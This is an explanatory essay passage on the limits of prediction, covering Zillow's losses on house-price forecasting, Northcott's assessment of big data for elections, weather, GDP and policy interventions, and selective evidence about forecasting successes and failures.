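The American property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018, planning to renovate and resell them quickly. The plan required forecasting house prices three to six months ahead. On 2 November 2021 the company announced that it would close the business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Rich Barton, its chief executive, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

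Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter. In the spring, by contrast, prices had risen faster than the company predicted. Barton told investors that the margin on each house had gone from a profit of nearly 6% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

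The size of the losses also depended on business decisions. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, so it had a large stock when price growth slowed. Two weeks before announcing the closure, it had stopped signing new contracts for the year because it lacked the workers to renovate the houses it already had. Delays made forecasting harder because Zillow had to predict prices further ahead. Barton also said that only about a tenth of serious sellers who requested an offer sold to Zillow, and that the business would have needed a lot of capital to grow.

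Buying houses can also cause losses that an ordinary test of accuracy would miss. Suppose two houses look identical in the data, but one has a better view and is worth $320,000, while the other is worth $300,000. A model that values both at $310,000 is right on average. If the buyer offers that price for each, only the owner of the cheaper house has reason to accept, and the buyer overpays by $10,000. Zillow did not say how much of its loss came from this effect. Its statements also don't show whether its forecasting method was worse than the alternatives or whether nobody could have predicted prices accurately enough. Zillow's larger rival Opendoor continued buying houses and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing market weakened.

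### Elections, weather, GDP and interventions

In *Big data and prediction* (2019), the philosopher Northcott examined four areas where people want better predictions: elections, the weather, GDP, and interventions suggested by economic experiments. He concluded that big data had improved predictions in these areas only a little or not at all, and that its prospects there were also limited.

Northcott's conclusion about the weather is now out of date, at least for forecasts up to ten days ahead, because learned models have since succeeded at making them. In another paper, he gave the weather in a month's time as an example of something notoriously hard to forecast. Better ten-day forecasts do not show that month-ahead forecasts have become easy.

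His caution is easier to defend for elections and GDP. There have been only 23 US presidential elections since modern polling began in the 1930s, and even millions of facts about each voter do not increase that number. More poll responses do not help much if the same kinds of people keep refusing to answer. GDP records cover only about a dozen US recessions since 1948, with different causes, and governments revise the figures long after forecasters have used them.

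The fourth area is hard because an intervention that works in one place may work less well in another. Smaller classes, for example, worked less well in California than in Tennessee.

Four deliberately chosen cases cannot show how often big data helps. Other evidence from forecasts in use is also selective. Google's errors became famous because the company published its flu estimates and the CDC published the figures to check them against. Zillow had to explain its losses to shareholders. A bank whose fraud detection works well, or a shop whose sales forecasts fail, may never publish its results.

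Defenders of simple rules also choose favourable examples. Katsikopoulos and colleagues praise a checklist for US presidential elections that the historian Allan Lichtman devised in the 1980s, because he used it to correctly predict Donald Trump's victory in 2016, when models based on polls favoured Hillary Clinton. In 2024 Lichtman used the same checklist to predict that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost to Trump.
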